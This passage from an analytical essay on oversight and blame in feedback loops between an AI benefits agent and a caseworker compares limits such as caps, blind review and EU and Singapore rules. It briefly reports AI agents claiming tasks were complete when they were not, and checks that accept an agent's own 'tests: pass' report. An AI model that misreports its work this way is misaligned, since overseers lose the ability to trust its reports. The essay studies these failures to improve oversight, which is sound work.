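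The general gave the same order in both versions, so it is hard to explain by his causal contribution alone why participants held him more responsible in one of them. Their judgment might still be justified, because sending a machine that makes its own decisions may be more reckless than sending an experienced pilot. Under tracing, he would then deserve more of the blame. Participants were not told whether he had any reason to distrust the machine. If he had taken every reasonable precaution, they may have blamed him because they wanted somebody to blame.

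Kneer and Christen worry about mistakes in the other direction too. People still held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bombs. A commander or a company could therefore benefit from having a machine do what a person would otherwise have done. The philosopher John Danaher has warned that manufacturers and users could deliberately exploit people's willingness to blame robots. A benefits office that told claimants "the system refused your claim" would be doing this in a small way.

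### Blaming the wrong part of a process

Judging a single event is easier than working out what went wrong in a long series of decisions. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people each played six rounds of a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many for attack. The player made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected the choices available later.

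The players' scores depended heavily on when they launched their defensive aircraft, and launching late and gradually worked best. The timing of their attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late while keeping the same defensive strategy. After a good game, they were more likely to leave their attacks unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed their failure on the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

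That interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment measured what the players changed, which may differ from what they blamed. Parakh and Feigh suggest that some players may have delayed their attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defence. Those players would have correctly identified their defence as the problem but chosen a poor way to fix it. The sample was also small.

This experiment resembles the benefits office more closely than the others because people made repeated decisions and had to work out afterwards which ones had mattered, although the advisers did not learn from the players. After losing several appeals, the office might send the caseworker on a training course, which is easy to arrange and looks like a response to the problem, but leave the agent's examples unchanged.

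## Limiting what a loop may do on its own

The invented benefits office could change its loop by weakening the influence that passes round it, or by limiting how many times it goes round before someone independent reviews it. Training the caseworker would leave the loop running as before. The office would change the loop to keep the harm small and to make sure someone can answer for whatever harm still occurs. That person needs to know what happened and have the authority to correct it.

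These aims can conflict. A second signature on every refusal gives the claimant another person to question but may not prevent any mistakes. A very accurate agent that nobody understands would harm few people, but nobody could explain its mistakes.

### A cap on round trips

Under a cap, the agent stops learning after a set number of round trips until someone outside the loop checks the results. In the office, an auditor who had never seen the agent's recommendations would decide a sample of recent refusals again. The office would then delete the examples the agent had gathered since the last check, except those the auditor had confirmed, and show the caseworker how their decisions had shifted.

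With a cap of two, the extra wrongful refusals rise from 1 percentage point to 1.72 and then 2.24, and the reset returns them to 1. Without the cap, they would settle at 3.57. The cap helps even if the office does not know its loop gain, which matters because the gain is hard to estimate from the early figures. At a gain of 0.90, the same cap limits the total to 2.71 points instead of 10. At a gain of 1.1, the cap stops the total at 3.31 points instead of letting it keep growing.

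The check takes time. Suppose 80 in every 100 claimants are entitled to the money, and the office used to wrongly refuse 2 per cent of those 80. The share of refusals that are wrong would rise from about 7 per cent to between 14 and 15 per cent after two round trips. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the auditor would have to decide about 130 refusals again, which is six days' work at 20 minutes each. With a cap of one round trip, the auditor would have to check more often, and each check would need about 205 refusals because the rise would be smaller. Holding the peak at 1.72 points instead of 2.24 would take more than twice the work over a year.

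Resetting only the agent will fail if the caseworker keeps the stricter standard, because the agent will learn the same strictness from new decisions. The next figure will then be 2.61 points, the same as without a reset. The caseworker could easily keep that standard, since even the simulated groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied could keep an opinion after its source was gone.

The check may also be less independent than it looks. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a software process that treats a task as finished once the agent has declared it complete, no subtasks remain open and the declaration has stayed the same through two confirmations. A later stage accepts the words "tests: pass" as proof that somebody ran the tests. Their code is only illustrative, but a study cited in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) found that live agents reported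 tasks as complete when they were not. An auditor who accepts the benefits agent's note that it has checked the earnings database is also relying on the agent's own report.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The office could instead hide the agent's recommendation on some claims until the caseworker has decided them. Suppose it does this for half of all claims, and that this cuts the caseworker's response to the agent from 0.8 to 0.4. The loop gain falls to 0.36, and the extra wrongful refusals settle at 1.56 points. The office also recovers faster. One round trip after the manager withdraws the request, 0.56 points remain, compared with 2.57 in the original loop.

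Halving the response is an optimistic assumption. In Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment, participants always answered before they saw the model's answer, and those first answers still became more biased. So having the caseworker note down a view before opening the recommendation is not enough. Even if the recommendation stays hidden until the decision is final, a habit learned on the other claims could carry over. If half of the caseworker's response came from such a habit, reviewing half the claims blind would reduce the response only to 0.6, and the total would settle at 2.17 points.

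Blind review probably works better when the reviewer has good information of their own. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County saw a faulty score but could compare it with the call they had heard and the family's records. A caseworker who decides blind from the agent's summary has much less independent information.

Blind review deprives caseworkers of the agent's help. The Los Angeles caseworkers got 49 per cent of questions right alone and 70 per cent with a chatbot's suggestions, so hiding the suggestions half the time would have lowered their accuracy to about 60 per cent. Those questions were unusually hard, and the loss on ordinary claims should be smaller. Blind review of one claim in twenty would lower accuracy very little, but it would hardly slow the loop, since wrongful refusals would still reach 3.16 points.

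### Not learning from influenced approvals

The office could also keep showing the caseworker the agent's recommendations but change what the agent learns from. It would record whether the caseworker had seen the recommendation before each decision, and exclude decisions made after seeing one from the agent's examples. If the agent learned nothing from approvals, the loop gain would be zero and the extra wrongful refusals would stay at the one point the manager's request caused.

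This looks like the best of the three limits for the office, because the caseworker keeps the agent's help on every claim. But the agent then needs other examples to learn from. Auditors' decisions are reliable but expensive. Successful appeals are cheaper, but nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received, so an agent that learned only from appeals would gradually become too lenient.

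Blind decisions could supply examples at a lower cost. If the caseworker decided half of the claims blind and the agent learned only from those, the agent would pick up the manager's strictness once and pass it on, and the average would be 1.36 extra points. This again assumes that the caseworker brings no habits from the other claims. If half of the caseworker's response to the agent is habit, the loop resumes with a gain of 0.36, and the average rises to 1.84.

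This limit would also stop a loop from spreading improvements. If a new law entitled more people to benefits and the caseworker began granting their claims, an agent that ignored approvals would keep recommending refusal until somebody updated it.

### What the limits do to the shares

These limits also make the harm easier to attribute, because all three reduce the part added by the loop, which is the part that is hard to divide:

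| Limit | Extra wrongful refusals (points) | Part added by the loop (points) | Caseworker's share, lowest and highest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.57 | 2.57 | 0.64 to 2.57 |
| Reset after two round trips (at the peak) | 2.24 | 1.24 | 0.31 to 1.24 |
| Blind review of half the claims | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.14 to 0.56 |
| No learning from approvals | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest share in each row comes from the Shapley value with four parties, and the highest from the but-for test. With no limit, the choice of method changes the caseworker's share by nearly two points. Blind review cuts that to less than half a point, so the people involved have much less to argue about. It also narrows the range of the manager's share from between 1 and 3.57 points to between 1 and 1.56.

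Even with these limits, the manager still has to explain a request that led the office to refuse people who qualified.

### Slowing down and pausing

A caseworker who needs 20 minutes to check a claim can check 21 a day. If 60 arrive each day and decisions can go out only as fast as caseworkers check them, the agency must either hire two more caseworkers or let a queue form. The queue would grow by 780 claims in a month of 20 working days, and waiting also harms people who need the money.

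The office might avoid this by letting the agent grant straightforward claims on its own and send the caseworker only the ones it would refuse. If those came to 20 a day, one person could read them all. But the office would pay some people who did not qualify, and nobody would notice. A caseworker who saw only doubtful claims might also forget what an ordinary one looks like.

Review capacity can also fall. Romanchuk and Bondar argue, without measuring it, that reviewers who work mainly from automated signals gradually stop using the original documents, and so become less able to check a decision even when they have the time. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, also warns that staff may lose their "tradecraft", and that this can threaten an organisation's ability to keep working. An office that set its pace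 at 21 claims a day should therefore test from time to time whether the caseworker can still check that many.

Pausing for human review only before actions that are hard to undo takes less of people's time than reviewing everything. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the examples of deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount. A refusal of benefits can also be hard to undo, even though the claimant can appeal, because the claimant may have borrowed money or lost a home by the time the appeal succeeds. The office could make refusals provisional for two weeks, pay the claimant in the meantime and ask for the missing payslip.

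Suppose this gets benefits to half of the people the office would have wrongly refused. If the agent still learns from the caseworker's first decisions, the extra wrongful refusals fall from 3.57 points to 1.79. If it learns only from the final outcomes, the loop gain also halves, and the extra refusals fall to 0.78 points. The office would also pay benefits to people who turned out not to qualify, and, as Robodebt showed, it would have to be careful about asking for the money back.

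A pause does not prevent harm that builds up through small steps. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but most of these meetings are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single message is serious enough to need approval, yet after a week the students have lost much of their supervision. The drift in the benefits office builds up in the same way.

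### An owner for the whole loop

Somebody therefore has to look at the pattern across decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend moving responsibility from single decisions to whole batches or systems. In the benefits office, somebody responsible for a month's refusals could notice that many of them were wrong. To see the drift, somebody would probably have to be responsible for the whole loop and compare one month with another.

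Each quality Thompson wants in an overseer removes an excuse, so an independent overseer cannot plead pressure and a knowledgeable one cannot plead ignorance. He also thinks organisations need new posts for oversight, because adding it to the duties of existing staff is not enough. This makes sense in the benefits office, where the manager wants fewer overpayments and so would be a poor judge of when strictness has gone too far. The owner should receive the auditor's results and the outcomes of appeals, and should be able to stop the agent from learning without the manager's permission.

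An owner without such powers would be a new moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a loop they could not control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can influence some parts of a process but not the more morally important ones. An owner who could reject a batch of refusals but not change the agent's examples would be in that position.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

If the office were in the EU, its agent would be a high-risk system under the AI Act. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples, lists as high-risk a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. The Commission exempts some simpler tools, such as one that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information before deciding. A supplier might turn the benefits agent into a summariser to gain this exemption, but a caseworker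 with 60 claims a day could not read much beyond the summaries, so the reason for the exemption would no longer hold.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for systems like the benefits agent from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Under the Act, systems that meet official harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. However, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that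 month.

Three articles matter most for a mixed loop. *Article 12*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It does not expressly require a record of which past decisions a benefits agent consulted, although an auditor would need that record to trace the agent's half of the loop.

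*Article 14*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system must come in a form that lets them understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, reject its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for reducing this bias as divided asymmetrically between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. Awareness may not achieve much, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the AI's suggestions contained errors.

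Article 14 is stricter about remote identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The article does not require this for refusing somebody's benefits, and it does not set a minimum time for each decision or require blind review.

The most relevant rule, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Stopping the agent from learning from approvals that its own outputs influenced is an obvious way to comply.

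It is less obvious whether an agent "continues to learn" if its model stays the same and only its store of examples grows. Such an agent should count, because its behaviour changes in much the same way, and because a supplier could otherwise avoid the rule by storing examples instead of retraining the model. The rule also concerns how developers build the system and does not mention the human half of the loop, which depends on the caseworker's sense of a normal refusal.

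The supplier bears most of these duties. Baum and colleagues note that the office would have to assign oversight to competent people, and that an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider. So the office might take on the supplier's duties too if the technician switched on a kind of learning that the supplier's original assessment had not covered. It is still uncertain how large a modification must be to have this effect.

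### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance and, unlike the three EU articles, deals specifically with agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, says the framework covers the measures organisations need to deploy agents responsibly. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It advises organisations to choose the points where a person must approve an action, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works.

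IMDA suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they override the agent. With response times, an office could spot a caseworker who spent two minutes approving a claim that takes 20 minutes to review. Override rates would be less informative unless the office mixed in claims that an auditor had already decided, so it could check whether the caseworker overrode the agent on the right ones.

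The framework describes agents by the range of actions they can take and by how freely they decide what to do. Neither measure covers how strongly an agent influences the people it learns from. The benefits agent looks safe by both measures because it can only make recommendations and a person reviews every one, which is the most cautious of the four levels of human involvement that IMDA describes. Yet the one point of extra wrongful refusals that the manager's request caused grew to 3.57. IMDA's recommendation to manage changes carefully, so that small ones do not have outsized effects, is more relevant to this problem.

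### Deciding what matters before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues think both usual forms of oversight fail with agents. Checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while looking for patterns afterwards may catch problems too late. They want people to do more of the work beforehand, which they call anticipatory oversight.

The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. After the agent has worked for a while, the person compares the record of its work with the agenda and revises the agenda. The research-group leader, for example, might find that she cares more about supervising students than her instructions suggested.

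The benefits agent's agenda might say that the office exists to pay everyone who qualifies, and that a missing payslip is not enough for a refusal when the earnings database has the missing information. It might also require the agent to stop if the refusal rate for any type of claim rose more than half a percentage point above its level on the day the office installed the agent. Because that baseline is fixed, it would not drift with the caseworker's decisions.

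A similar disagreement arose over autonomous weapons. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, one side held that careful planning and targeting procedures are enough to keep humans in control, while the other insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Baum and colleagues want both kinds of oversight, with the agenda determining when a person must step in.

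One proposal applies Kiener's strict answerability to the person in charge, who had the chance to take precautions and must therefore answer for harms within their role. That person may also be to blame if they wrote a poor agenda or did not read the records. If the agenda was reasonable but the technology could not follow it, the provider must answer too.

This only partly fits the benefits office. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and leave out cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge. They also do not discuss the fact that their cycle of writing, inspecting and revising is itself a mixed loop. They expect each revision to improve the agenda, but a manager who had grown used to refusals over missing payslips might read the records, find nothing wrong and write the practice into the agenda. Baum and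 colleagues do want the people affected to be able to challenge what the agent does. In a loop, this is essential because those people may be the only ones whose standards have not shifted.

They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires all this and the technology does not yet allow it, organisations should wait to use the agent. They think current systems probably do not meet these requirements.

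### When limits do more harm than good

Waiting is hard to justify if people do the job worse than the agent. Suppose caseworkers without an agent wrongly refuse 7 in every 100 people entitled to the money, while the office with its agent began at 2. Even after the full drift, the office wrongly refuses 5.57, so removing the agent would harm more people than the loop does. But if the office kept the agent's advice and stopped it learning from approvals, it would wrongly refuse 3. An office can therefore have good reason to use an agent without having good reason to let it learn from decisions it has influenced.

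Some limits would make decisions worse. Requiring caseworkers to overturn a certain share of recommendations would encourage the mistake made by the weaker students in Douer and Meyer's study, who relied on themselves when they should have copied a strong aid. More review may also help little where other safeguards work, which may be why less human review did no obvious harm at the software company that doubled its output.

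A limit can also exist only on paper, which Baum and colleagues call "oversight theatre". If the office sent the auditor 130 refusals to clear in an afternoon, each would get less than two minutes. This would be worse than no check, because the record would show that an independent person had reviewed the loop, and the next claimant to complain would be less likely to be believed.

The right limits also depend on facts the office will not have at the start, such as how strongly the caseworker responds to the agent. The office could begin with tight limits and relax them if the auditor's samples show no drift. The owner of the loop should decide whether to relax them, because the caseworker and the manager may have got used to the higher refusal rate.
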